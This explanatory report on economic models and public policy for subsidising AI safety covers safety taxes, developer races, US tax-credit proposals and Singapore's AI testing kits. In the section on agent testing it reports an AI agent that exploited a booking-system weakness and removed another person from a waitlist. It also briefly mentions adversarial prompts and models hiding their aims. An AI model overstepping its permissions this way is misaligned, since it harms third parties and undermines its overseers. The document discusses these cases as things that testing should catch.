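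The required minimum looks best in the table, since it costs the firm only $1,200 more than no policy and the government pays no subsidy. But Tsoy assumes that the regulator detects every firm that falls short and audits firms for a fixed administrative cost. With thousands of small firms, audits would be expensive and many violations would go unnoticed. The government would have to check subsidy claims too, but it wouldn't have to find the firms, because they come forward to claim the money.

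*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a general-purpose developer that invests first and a specialist firm that then adapts the technology. In this model, a low safety requirement on the specialist can make the final product less safe than it would be with no requirement. Tsoy does not find this effect and attributes the difference to how the two models treat costs, competition and bargaining.

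Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents. If the regulator only moves existing liability from the firms to the provider, safety does not change, because the provider raises its fees to cover the cost. New liability can increase safety, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which tends to reduce safety.

The model leaves out catastrophes and assumes that AI does not let one firm drive its competitors out of business. When Tsoy adds harm to consumers, the model also shows a rebound effect. Safer AI lowers a firm's costs, so the firm produces more, which creates more chances for accidents. If training cannot prevent most of those accidents, the best level of safety investment may be lower than if harm to consumers were left out.

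### Who keeps the subsidy

Part of a subsidy paid to a firm that uses AI can end up with the AI provider. In Tsoy's model, the provider and each firm bargain over how to divide the gain from using AI, and a subsidy increases that gain. The half-price offer was worth about $5,900 to the firm. With a subscription fee and equal bargaining power, the provider would collect half of that through a higher fee. The firm would still raise its safety to 141 units, because a fixed fee does not change the value of the next unit of safety.

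The outcome can be worse when the provider also controls how easy its model is to adapt. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses a subsidy that a deploying firm receives for each unit of model use, over two periods, with a rival provider appearing in the second. The original provider chooses a high or low fee and decides how open to be, for example by publishing documentation, tools or the model itself. Openness makes adaptation cheaper, but the firm can reuse what it learns from published material if it moves to the rival. Experience with the provider's own model gives the firm a reason to stay.

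A provider may therefore charge a low fee at first, so that the firm uses the model heavily and becomes attached to it. A subsidy makes the firm use more at any fee, which makes the high fee more profitable. In the paper's numerical illustration, the low fee is 0.8, the high fee is 2.5 and the subsidy is 0.5. If the provider switches to the high fee, the firm pays 2.0 after the subsidy, up from 0.8 before the subsidy existed. The provider also becomes less open, to keep the firm from leaving. The firm then does less adaptation, which includes evaluating the model's behaviour. Both the firm and its customers are worse off, even before counting the public money.

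Under other conditions, the same subsidy leads the provider to open its model fully and let the firm move to the rival later. Both providers, the firm and its customers then gain, though not necessarily by more than the subsidy costs.

Each switch depends on how much experience with one model lowers the cost of adapting it again, and happens only within a narrow range of this effect. With the values in the illustration, the harmful switch occurs when the effect is between about 0.180 and 0.187, on a scale that runs to about 0.26, and the beneficial one when it is between about 0.050 and 0.066. Outside these ranges, the provider leaves its fee unchanged and the firm keeps the discount, partly because the provider has only two fees to choose from. A real provider could raise its fee by a small amount, such as 5%, so it would probably take some of the subsidy much more often, though the dramatic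 reversal may be rare.

Xu and colleagues mention two parallels from other industries. More generous housing vouchers raised rents but did little to improve the homes, and subsidised fertiliser partly replaced fertiliser that farmers would have bought anyway. For AI, they suggest examining conditions on both price and openness, since a provider that cannot raise its fee might restrict its model instead. They do not test whether such conditions would work.

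### The safety tax

Additional safety training can make a model less useful, a loss that researchers call a safety tax or alignment tax. Tsoy assumes that this loss never occurs.

Definitions of the tax differ in what they count. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, for models that reason before they answer. If a model solves 80 of 100 problems before the training and 74 afterwards, the tax is six points, and if its score rises, there is no tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) also counts the difficulty of putting a method into practice, and argues that developers are more likely to adopt methods with a low tax. A broader definition covers any extra burden of making an AI system safe, including the financial cost.

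*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a reasoning model on two sets of safety examples. The set that made the model safer also reduced its general abilities more. The survey reports that some techniques reduce the loss but do not remove it.

A subsidy can cover the financial part of the tax but not the lost performance, such as the six problems the model no longer solves or the 999 harmless messages the travel agency's guardrail blocked. To address those losses, a government could fund research into safety methods that reduce performance less. Companies might then adopt these methods without further help.

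### A race between developers

The safety tax matters most when companies are competing to build the most advanced AI. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models such a race. Its results apply to the few companies at the frontier, not to businesses such as a dental practice that uses a chatbot.

Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance raises its chance of winning. With two developers, one that has twice the other's performance wins two times out of three. The winner gets a prize, but if any developer causes a disaster, nobody gets the prize and everyone bears a loss. Two equations describe what the computing produces (the letters have different meanings from those in Tsoy's model):

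p = B × X_p^β

s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

X_p and X_s are the amounts of computing spent on performance and safety, and p is the resulting performance. Safety, s, is the odds that the developer does not cause a disaster, so an s of 9 means a 90% chance of avoiding one. A and B measure how productive the developer is at each task, while α and β measure how much additional computing helps. The parameter θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves, so a high θ means a high safety tax.

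Making computing cheaper lets developers buy more of it for both performance and safety. Whether the outcome is safer depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, and a developer with a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster buys four times as much computing for each purpose. Its performance doubles. The extra safety work alone would double s, but the higher performance divides s by 2^θ.

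| θ | Change in s | Chance of avoiding a disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9 to 12.7 | 93% |
| 1 | 9 to 9 | 90% |
| 2 | 9 to 4.5 | 82% |

For identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that cheaper computing makes a disaster more likely when θ is above α/β and less likely when it is below. Nobody has measured θ for advanced AI, so we don't know which case applies to the industry. The equations were too complex to solve exactly, so the team used a computer to find the outcome for many combinations of values. The results held in every case they checked, but they have not been proved.

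### Why a modest subsidy can backfire

In the model, a government that subsidises the lagging developer to prevent one company from dominating can make the race more dangerous. The subsidy brings the two developers closer together, which gives each more reason to move computing from safety to performance. When θ is fairly high, subsidising the leader is safer than subsidising the laggard, because a leader with a comfortable advantage is freer to be careful. When θ is higher still, subsidising neither is safest. When θ is low, subsidising the laggard can be better, since a developer that is far behind may neglect safety to catch up.

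Subsidising the more cautious developer can also reduce safety. Suppose one developer expects a disaster to do more harm than its rival expects. A modest subsidy makes the cautious developer a stronger competitor, and the rival responds by cutting its safety work, perhaps by more than the cautious developer can make up for. If the rival received the money instead, it would face less pressure, and the cautious developer would cut its own safety work by less than the rival would have. For many of the parameter values that Jensen and colleagues tried, subsidising the less cautious developer gave the safer outcome.

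The result changes if the cautious developer is the one that believes safety is hard to achieve. Subsidising that developer is better when only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is almost effortless, but often not when the two disagree only moderately.

A very large subsidy to one developer always works in the model. Once nobody can catch up, that developer has no reason to hurry and can spend its subsidized computing on safety. This result assumes that the prize has a fixed size. If better performance is valuable in itself, the winner still has a reason to keep improving it. The policy also effectively creates a monopoly, and the model does not include the resulting harm to everyone else.

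*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) provides some experimental evidence that people cut corners when they fall behind. In the experiment, paired volunteers chose between safe and unsafe development in each round. An unsafe choice moved a player forward 1.5 steps instead of one, but risked a setback. The analysis covered 338 people. Those who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, but the effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Imitation was a clearer pattern, with players taking more risks after their opponent had done so.

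This evidence is weak because neither preregistered hypothesis held up, and the findings about race position came from later exploration of the data. The experiment also did not include a subsidy. If the effect is real, giving money to a laggard might have opposite effects on the two sides, calming the laggard but alarming the leader.

### Money for computing and money for safety

Jensen and colleagues studied cheaper computing, which a developer can use for anything, so their warnings may not apply to subsidies that pay only for safety. *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen's plain-language summary, makes this distinction. It concludes that changing prices alone does not look especially promising and that a discount for developers who pass a safety audit would probably be much better, though this is a judgment rather than a result of the model. In an earlier race model that Jensen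 and colleagues describe, both rewards for safe development and taxes on unsafe development could reduce risk, but only the taxes could go too far and hold back useful innovation.

A safety grant can still end up funding performance. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on safety and $90 million on performance, then receives a $5 million safety grant. If it wants only $10 million worth of safety, it can move $5 million of its own money to performance. The grant then in effect subsidizes performance, for the same reason that Tsoy's free baseline of 60 units left the total at 100. A matching grant or a tax credit on additional safety spending avoids part of this problem because it lowers the price of the next unit of safety.

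Even when the money produces more safety, developers may respond by going faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories during a period in which AI progresses from automating the work of machine learning engineers to surpassing human scientists. Each laboratory devotes 50% of its computing power to making AI more capable and 5% to safety. The period lasts 18 months and carries a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan took these figures from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they describe a scenario rather than measurements.

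In one version of the model, safety research becomes 25% more productive. If the laboratories kept the same speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But a month of delay now prevents less danger, so they have less reason to wait. They raise the share of computing that goes to capabilities from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. About a quarter of the improvement is lost, and for larger productivity gains the loss is between 29% and 34%. In another version, every laboratory has to spend 25% of its computing on safety instead of 5%. The share for capabilities rises to 75%, and the risk falls to 54%. If all three laboratories also followed a common speed limit, the risk would be about 4%.

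Laboratories hurry mostly because of competition. A laboratory that delays bears the whole loss from arriving later, while its rivals get most of the benefit of the lower risk. It may also lose commercial leadership. The fear of losing leadership accounts for between 39% and 91% of the difference in risk between racing and a common limit, depending on the order in which the calculation removes the two causes. With a starting risk of 25% instead of 75%, the range is 20% to 69%. A laboratory that slows down alone achieves little. If it slows to the pace of the common limit, the other two slow down only partly, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%.

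Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and independent audits but doesn't limit the speed of AI development. In the model, it can reduce risk through better safety work, but it does not slow the race. The same would be true of public money for safety tools at these companies.

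In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about faster safety progress. In their model, two firms choose how quickly to develop AI while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. AI poses no risk as long as it stays within what that knowledge can handle. When safety knowledge advances faster, the firms can develop AI faster without danger, so they give up less by staying within the limit.

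Suppose profits would grow by 5% a year if both firms raced, and racing brings a constant risk of disaster. If safety knowledge advances at a fifth of the firms' top speed, both are better off holding back once the risk exceeds 4% a year. If it advances at four fifths of top speed, that threshold falls to 1%. The laboratories in Gan's model speed up when safety improves, partly because no pace reduces their risk to zero.

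Paying for safety research could therefore make restraint easier, but Fudenberg and Koh find that it cannot guarantee restraint. Even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the firms can advance, at some levels of risk each firm will race if it expects the other to.

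## Tax credits for AI safety in the United States

The two most developed American proposals for subsidising AI safety use the tax system. A $1 million tax credit saves a profitable company $1 million, whereas a $1 million deduction saves it $210,000 at the US corporate rate of 21%, because a deduction only reduces taxable income.

### A credit for developers

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *AI Security Tax Incentive* proposes a 25% credit for research in its eight areas of AI safety and security. To claim it, a developer would have to:

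- spend more on this research than in the previous year;
- publish its findings, apart from details that would create a security risk;
- maintain a public safety policy that covers risk assessment, security, human oversight and incident response.

The credit would expire after ten years, which would force Congress to review it. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, would run the credit.

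Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (2025) reported in March that the group was asking Republicans to put the credit in that year's budget package. Republicans had almost no interest in new AI regulation, so a financial incentive looked easier to pass. Congress passed the package in July without the credit, but restored the immediate deduction for domestic research costs, which helps both safety and capability research.

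### Three million dollars or half a million

If a developer's safety spending rises from $10 million to $12 million, a 25% credit is worth $3 million if it applies to all $12 million, but only $0.5 million if it applies just to the $2 million increase.

The text supports the larger figure, since it offers the credit on "qualifying investments" and lists the increase as a condition for claiming it. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's explanation of the proposal, Haykel calculates a $10 million credit for a developer with $40 million in qualifying spending, without subtracting anything for the previous year. But Haykel also writes that the condition ensures the credit rewards new investment instead of subsidising existing investment, and only the smaller figure would fit that aim.

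The same example calls the $10 million "tax-exempt" income, which would make it a deduction worth $2.1 million. This is probably a mistake, since both documents otherwise describe a credit.

The existing federal research credit offers a third formula. According to Compute Law Blog, its simplified version pays 14% of a company's research spending above half its average for the previous three years. If the developer spent $10 million in each of those years and $12 million this year, it would get 14% of $7 million, or $980,000.

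| Formula | Credit | Public cost per dollar of increase |
|---|---|---|
| 25% of all safety spending | $3 million | $1.50 |
| 25% of the increase | $0.5 million | $0.25 |
| Existing research credit | $0.98 million | $0.49 |

Under the first formula, the government pays $3 million for at most $2 million of additional safety work, and for none if the developer would have expanded its safety team anyway. The formula also has a cliff. A developer that spends exactly $10 million again gets nothing, while one that spends a dollar more gets $2.5 million.

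The second formula costs the government little but gives developers a weak incentive. An extra dollar of spending earns 25 cents this year, but it also raises the baseline for next year, which reduces that year's credit by 25 cents. If its spending keeps growing, the developer gains only a year's interest on the 25 cents, or about one cent at 5%. The existing research credit gives a stronger incentive, because an extra dollar earns 14 cents now and reduces credits over the next three years by a total of 7 cents.

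### Racing to Safety

*Racing to Safety* (2026), a law review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, claims that AI laboratories spend tens or even hundreds of dollars on capabilities for every dollar they spend on safety. It argues that a tax incentive can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable, so the United States could encourage safety without holding back its companies in a race with China. The article proposes combining a credit for safety research, a credit for buyers of secure AI products, and the recapture of tax benefits from unsafe developers.

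The tax scholar Doron Narotzki, who reviewed a 2025 draft of the article, lists the research spending that would count: training staff in secure design, alignment research, testing against attacks, and work to make a model's decisions understandable. Because good safety metrics are lacking, the draft proposes starting with broad categories that an auditor can verify and refining them later.

Under recapture, a developer whose AI causes a serious safety failure would have to repay earlier tax benefits, and the money would fund public safety research. But a developer can repay only what it has received. If recapture covered only the safety credit, a developer that had claimed $3 million for safety research could owe $3 million after an accident, while a rival that had done no safety research would owe nothing. Recapturing the ordinary research credit as well would reduce this problem. The escalating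 tax penalties in the 2025 draft, which TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025) summarised, would also reduce it, because they would apply whether or not a company had claimed anything.

### The buyers' credit

The plan would reach ordinary businesses through its credit for buyers. In the version Arbel described in April 2026, the credit would be perhaps 10%. The travel agency from the earlier example might spend $3,000 a year on a certified AI service and get $300 back, which could decide its choice between two similar services.

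The credit would do little for the agency's own safety practice. The certificate would cover properties of the underlying model, such as resistance to attacks and safeguards against misuse, but not the documents the agency loads into its chatbot. The credit also grows with use, so an agency that sent twice as many messages would get twice as much money without being any safer. Agencies that already used a certified service would get the credit too, and the provider could take part of it by raising its price.

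Arbel expects the larger effect to be on providers. When the United States gave tax advantages to buyers of energy-efficient appliances, Korean and Japanese manufacturers redesigned their products to qualify. AI providers, including foreign ones, might seek safety certificates for the same reason, and small firms would then rent safer models whether or not they claimed the credit. This depends on certifiers being able to measure safety well, which is harder than measuring an appliance's electricity use because there is no agreed test for whether a model is hiding its aims. Arbel accepts that a complete set of criteria may not exist yet and would begin with common-sense requirements, updated once or twice a year.

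### Changing how rich laboratories divide their money

Arbel argues more broadly that positive incentives can become law when regulation cannot. They can also improve later regulation, since techniques developed with public support could become the standard of reasonable care that courts apply in negligence cases. A subsidy would also strengthen the people inside the laboratories who already argue for more safety work.

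Arbel intends the research credit to change how the laboratories divide their money, not to finance them, since they already have plenty. OpenAI, for example, publicly committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to a safety team but, by Arbel's account, gave the team only 1% to 2%. A credit would matter when a research director decides where to send the next team of engineers or cluster of chips.

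With a 25% credit, a $10 million safety project costs a profitable laboratory $7.5 million. Whether that changes the laboratory's decision depends on what else its engineers could do. If they could build a feature worth $50 million, a saving of $2.5 million is unlikely to matter. It could change the decision if the alternative is a marginal product improvement. Arbel calls the incentives to invest in capabilities "saturated", but if capabilities are already that profitable, a modest credit may not shift much investment to safety.

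Arbel would offer prestige as well as money, for instance through a presidential medal for safety research. One precedent is the Voluntary Protection Programs run by the US workplace safety regulator. Workplaces generally need a below-average injury rate to join, so selection may explain much of why participants' rates are about 50% below their industry's average.

### What a small firm could claim

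A start-up that owes no tax gains nothing from an ordinary credit. In a footnote, Haykel suggests that the credit could be refundable for developers running at a loss. It could also be transferable or tradeable, so that the start-up could pass it to a company that owes tax. The proposal itself includes none of these features.

A company that cannot use the existing research credit immediately can carry it forward for up to 20 years, but the delay reduces its value. If a start-up earned a $60,000 credit today and made its first profit in ten years, the credit would be worth about $28,000 today at 8% interest. Strike Tax's *AI and the R&D Tax Credit* describes a faster option for companies with less than $5 million in gross receipts and fewer than five years of revenue, which can use up to $500,000 of the credit a year against payroll taxes. If Congress extended that rule to a safety credit,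 a start-up with employees could benefit well before it made a profit.

Evidence from Canada suggests that cash refunds increase research spending by small companies. In 2004, Canada made more small companies eligible for its more generous research credit. *Tax Credits and Small Firm R&D Spending* (Agrawal, Rosell and Simcoe, 2020) compared these companies with similar ones whose eligibility had not changed and found a 17% increase in research spending. The increase was larger among companies that received the credit as a refund because they owed no tax.

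A refund would still not help most small firms, because the credit Haykel describes is for developers of frontier models, the most advanced ones. Even without that limit, a travel agency that buys a guardrail for $2,000 would not qualify, because the eight areas all consist of research or development rather than buying tools. Existing tax law is similar. According to Strike Tax, a company that uses off-the-shelf AI unchanged earns no research credit, though one that improves its own product through experiments may earn it. The law also excludes routine quality testing, which probably includes the agency's 200 questions about baggage and refunds.

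The 2025 draft by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel may be more generous. A summary of Arbel (2025), in *TAX LEVERS FOR A SAFER AI FUTURE*, lists deploying safety measures, as well as research, among the activities that incentives should encourage. A rule that broad might cover a company that installed monitoring software. It might also cover much ordinary software spending, and the tax agency would have to tell the two apart.

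The rule on publishing findings could help small firms indirectly. But a developer could satisfy it by publishing a paper that explains a new guardrail, without releasing the guardrail itself. A small firm such as a travel agency would then need someone else to turn the paper into software.

### Calling capability work safety work

Better training can make a model both more reliable and more useful. A developer that plans to spend $100 million on such training for commercial reasons could describe $20 million of it as alignment research and claim a $5 million tax credit without changing the work. Relabelling could also satisfy the rule on higher spending, because moving $2 million of existing work into the safety budget looks the same as spending $2 million more on safety.

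Arbel regards the risk that safety subsidies will end up funding capabilities as the most serious objection to research subsidies, and notes that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability. Arbel replies that laboratories already have strong reasons to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to devise elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, especially since exposure would damage their reputation. The plan also includes attestation and audits. In the 2025 draft, the IRS would draw on its experience with research credit claims, require detailed documentation and use industry benchmarks as they emerge.

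The first part of this reply addresses the diversion of money into capability research, which is a different problem from relabeling. A laboratory that relabels does the research it had already planned and collects the credit. This takes only a generous description of a project that really does improve reliability. The rest of the reply relies on audits, but Narotzki reports that the draft itself acknowledges how hard it is to tell genuine efforts from superficial ones without accepted metrics, and that tax authorities may lack the expertise to judge the claims.

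### Evidence from research credits

Tax credits for ordinary research seem to increase it. *Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending?* (Rao, 2016) estimated the effect using confidential US tax records from 1981 to 1991 and changes in the credit's rules. A 10% fall in the cost of research led the average company to raise its research spending, relative to sales, by 19.8% in the short run. These are reported figures, so they could include some other spending relabelled as research.

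Patents provide a partial check on whether companies that claim research tax relief do more research or only reclassify other costs. In 2008, Britain raised the size limit for its more generous research relief. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023) compared companies just below the new limit with companies just above it, which should otherwise have been much alike. Research spending roughly doubled among the newly eligible companies, and their patents rose by about 60%. Companies cannot produce patents by reclassifying costs, so at least part of the extra research was real.

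Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, checked a random sample of claims for research tax relief from 2020–21 and estimated that error and fraud made up 24.4% of the cost of the small-company scheme. The authority had two decades of experience with claims for research in general, and claims for AI safety would be harder to judge.

The most direct measurement of relabelling comes from China, where a company could cut its profit tax rate from 25% to 15% by spending more than a set share of its sales on research. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, found that companies clustered just above the required share and that many had reached it partly by recording administrative costs as research. They estimated that relabelling accounted for 24.2% of reported research spending.

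That policy resembles the American proposal because both give a company a large benefit all at once when it crosses a threshold. If the developer in the earlier example relabelled at the same rate, $2.9 million of its $12 million would not be safety research, which is more than the entire $2 million increase. In the team's simulations, a threshold did work better than an ordinary credit when relabelling was common. But the Chinese threshold was a share of sales, whereas the American one would be the company's own spending the year before, which a company could more easily exceed by a token amount.

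### What the orphan drug credit achieved

Both Arbel and the 2025 draft use the Orphan Drug Act of 1983 as their model. The law encouraged companies to develop drugs for rare diseases, which had too few patients to make the drugs profitable, and regulators approved hundreds of such drugs in the following decades. Arbel argues that drug companies already had money and that the law's tax credit changed where they spent it.

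The number of approvals does not measure the effect of the credit alone. The law also gave each drug seven years without competition from the same drug for the same disease, which may have been worth more to a company than the original credit of 50% of clinical trial costs. Some of the drugs would have appeared anyway as medicine advanced.

*Market Incentives and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Yin, 2008) compares new clinical trials for rare diseases with trials for more common ones, before and after the Orphan Drug Act. Among rare diseases, trials for the more prevalent ones rose by roughly two thirds and stayed higher, while trials for the rarest rose only slightly and briefly. The subsidy worked best where a market nearly existed already. If the same holds for AI, a tax credit would bring more work on reliability than on catastrophic risks, because customers pay only for reliability.

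Companies also stretched the definition by developing drugs for subgroups of common diseases, which could qualify if the subgroup was small enough. Yin's second study, *R&D Policy, Agency Costs and Innovation in Personalized Medicine* (2009), attributed about half of the research that the law stimulated to such subgroups. Some of those drugs were valuable, so this was not simply abuse, but it was not what Congress had set out to subsidize. Eyal admires the credit but seems to share this concern, since Eyal (2026) lists a paper in progress called "Clawing Back the Orphan Drug Windfall".

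Orphan drugs are an easy case for a tax authority because a disease counts as rare in the United States if it affects fewer than 200,000 people, and a regulator decides whether the drug works. AI safety research has no such threshold or regulator.

### US policy in December 2026

In April, Arbel's political case for tax credits was that Congress had little appetite for mandates. That case has since changed. By early December, members had put forward three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

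- The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model.
- The revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. Its sponsors include one Republican, and they had published an outline on 19 November, announced in Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

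None of these proposals is law. Until one passes, federal policy rests largely on the voluntary accord that six large companies signed in September, which gives them until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. The accord does not provide tools to businesses such as dental practices or travel agencies.

The comparison of the three bills by Hashim and colleagues also doesn't mention any money for smaller firms' safety tools. The debate over small firms is mostly about sparing them from regulation. When Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July, Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the bill's requirements would vary with the size of the developer. The Office of Rep. Obernolte praised the bill for sparing smaller innovators from red tape. Exemptions save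 small firms compliance costs but don't make their chatbots safer.

The closest thing to public funding for basic tools was in an earlier draft, from June. *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from the office of Rep. Trahan, describes $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029 for the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The centre would evaluate AI systems, write voluntary guidelines on AI security and support tools that detect AI-generated content. Any firm could use the published guidelines for free. Cybersecurity Dive reported that the same draft would require the federal cybersecurity agency to award grants to American developers of critical open-source software. Those grants would go to toolmakers, but not specifically to makers of AI safety tools. The $100 million was only an authorisation, so Congress would have to pass a separate spending bill before the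 centre received any money.

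## Singapore and the United Kingdom: public money for AI testing

Singapore and the United Kingdom have gone further than the United States and already support AI testing with public money. Singapore gives away testing software and guidance, introduces firms to outside testers and accredits the testers. The United Kingdom also gives away software and has set aside money to develop new ways to test. Both governments describe this as support for AI assurance, which means measuring how trustworthy an AI system is and showing the result to others. Besides safer practice, they want firms to adopt AI faster and hope to build a testing industry.

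### Singapore's free software

Singapore's programmes come from the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, and its non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation. The foundation gives away two toolkits. The older one, AI Verify, combines standardised tests with a checklist of how a company manages its AI, based on 11 principles. One item recommends regular tests for safety and possible harms. According to the foundation's *Resource Library*, a firm can use the toolkit to show, without great expense, that it follows an international standard for AI management.

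A firm could complete the checklist and still have a chatbot that gives wrong answers. The second toolkit, Project Moonshot, tests the chatbot itself. It combines red-teaming with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with fixed rules for scoring the replies.

The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* explains how to test an application for leaks of confidential data. The user selects the application, enters an access key so that Moonshot can send it messages, and chooses the test. A second AI model then judges the replies. Moonshot is free, but the firm normally has to pay for the judging model. The access key could be a bigger obstacle for the travel agency in the earlier example. If the agency bought its chatbot as part of a website package, it may not have a key, and perhaps none of its twelve employees would know how to get one.

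### The Starter Kit

IMDA's Starter Kit is a voluntary guide to what to test and how. IMDA's 2025 draft covered four risks: hallucination, undesirable content, data disclosure and vulnerability to adversarial prompts, which are messages written to make an AI system break its rules. More than 60 companies commented on the draft. The first full version, *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), added a fifth risk, bias in decision making. The examples in the table are invented.

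| Risk | Example at the travel agency | How the kit would test for it |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination and inaccuracy | The chatbot invents a cancellation fee | Ask about the firm's own documents and about topics outside them |
| Bias in decision making | It offers fewer refunds to customers with foreign names | Change only the name and see whether the decision changes |
| Undesirable content | It insults a customer | Measure how often this happens and how easy it is to provoke |
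| Data leakage | It reveals a stranger's itinerary | Try to extract the sensitive data that the chatbot can reach |
| Adversarial prompts | A customer talks it into ignoring the refund rules | Try attacks in messages and attacks hidden in documents it reads |

A firm following the kit first decides which risks matter and what score counts as a pass. It then tests the whole application and, if the results are poor, tests parts such as the filters or the document search to find the cause. Finally, it decides whether the application is ready for customers.

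IMDA does not set a universal pass mark, because a medical diagnosis tool needs to be more accurate than a chatbot that answers general enquiries. This is sensible, but it leaves the hardest decision, which is what score is good enough, to a firm that may never have tested an AI system.

The kit recommends ready-made benchmarks for some risks, but not for bias or data leakage, because bias depends on the decisions an application makes and leakage depends on the records it can access. When IMDA published the kit in January 2026, its benchmarks for Singapore's laws and general facts were still in development. A firm would therefore have to write some of its own tests, even though the software and guide are free.

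In October, IMDA published a second kit, for AI agents. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents* (Chee, 2026) reported that the kit checks which tools an agent used, what information it accessed and whether it stayed within its permissions. IMDA's chief executive, Ng Cher Pong, gave the example of an agent asked to book a gym class, which found a weakness in the booking system and removed someone else from the waiting list. A test that looked only at the result might have recorded a successful booking. *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (AsiaOne, 2026) noted that the kit therefore examines an agent's actions throughout the task.

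### Pairing firms with outside testers

In February 2025, IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation began a pilot that matched 17 organisations using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. The foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) lists the participants, most of which were large organisations or technology companies, including the bank Standard Chartered and the operator of Singapore's airport. Twelve of the 17 applications were for internal users, and the other five were for customers or the public.

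Most testers used a few hundred test cases. Many projects took 50 to 100 hours in total, spread over two to four weeks, though a few took hundreds of hours. The most common difficulty, in 13 of the 17 cases, was finding or creating realistic test data. Free software does little to solve this problem, because only the firm knows what its customers ask and which answers are right.

The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, in July 2025. A firm applies, and the foundation introduces it to suitable testers. The firm negotiates terms with one of them, and the two have three months to finish the test and write a case study for publication. The test results stay confidential. Despite its name, the programme does not provide a software environment for testing.

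The programme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). That total appears to include the pilot, because *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* (Roy Choudhury, 2026) counts the 30 from February 2025. This is about two applications a month, and at that rate testing 1,000 would take about 42 years.

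The programme is small partly because IMDA set it up to learn from unusual cases. Under the rules published in 2025, an application has to add to what IMDA and the foundation already know, for example by covering a new type of AI system or a new industry. If one travel agency's chatbot had been through the programme, another agency's might not qualify. This makes sense for research that feeds into the Starter Kit, but a subsidy for basic tools would need to reach many companies with similar systems.

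Changi General Hospital, the technology company NCS and the software company Fourtitude each had an application in the pilot and another in the latest group of 13. The 30 applications therefore came from at most 27 organisations. The returning organisations probably found the testing useful, but they may also have been unusually committed to it from the start.

### Testing a hospital's report summariser

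Changi General Hospital's pilot application reads a patient's colonoscopy reports and the laboratory reports on the tissue. It writes a summary for the doctor and follows American medical guidelines to recommend when the patient should next be examined. The AI Verify Foundation's *CGH x Softserve* (2025) describes how SoftServe, a software consultancy, tested the application.

The hospital already used a free, off-the-shelf measure to score the summaries. It wanted to know whether an automated score was reliable enough to trust, because otherwise a person would have to check every summary. SoftServe and the hospital replaced the single score with several smaller checks:

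1. The hospital prepared about 100 anonymised reports from past patients, and specialists supplied the correct facts and recommendation for each.
2. The hospital changed its instructions to the AI model so that the application listed eight key facts, such as the number of polyps, in a format that software could read.
3. SoftServe's software compared each fact with the specialists' answer.
4. The software compared the recommendation with the specialists' recommendation.
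5. SoftServe also turned the medical guidelines into computer code, to check whether the application's recommendation followed from the facts it had listed.

None of these checks needed a second AI model as judge, so the hospital did not have to worry about the judge's mistakes.

The accuracy scores are confidential, but the case study includes some general findings. The application sometimes got a fact wrong and still made the right recommendation, because the other facts led to the same conclusion. Testing only the recommendation would have missed these errors, which could change the recommendation for another patient. Extracting the facts one at a time appeared much more accurate than extracting all eight at once, but this comparison is weak because the one-at-a-time method seems to have helped produce the answer key.

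The test took about 30 hours of the two teams' time, and the cost of running the AI model was minimal. But 100 reports are too few for a medical application. For example, if it had hypothetically made the right recommendation for 95 of them, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. The case study suggests that measuring accuracy in real use would require about 1,000 examples with answers supplied by specialists.

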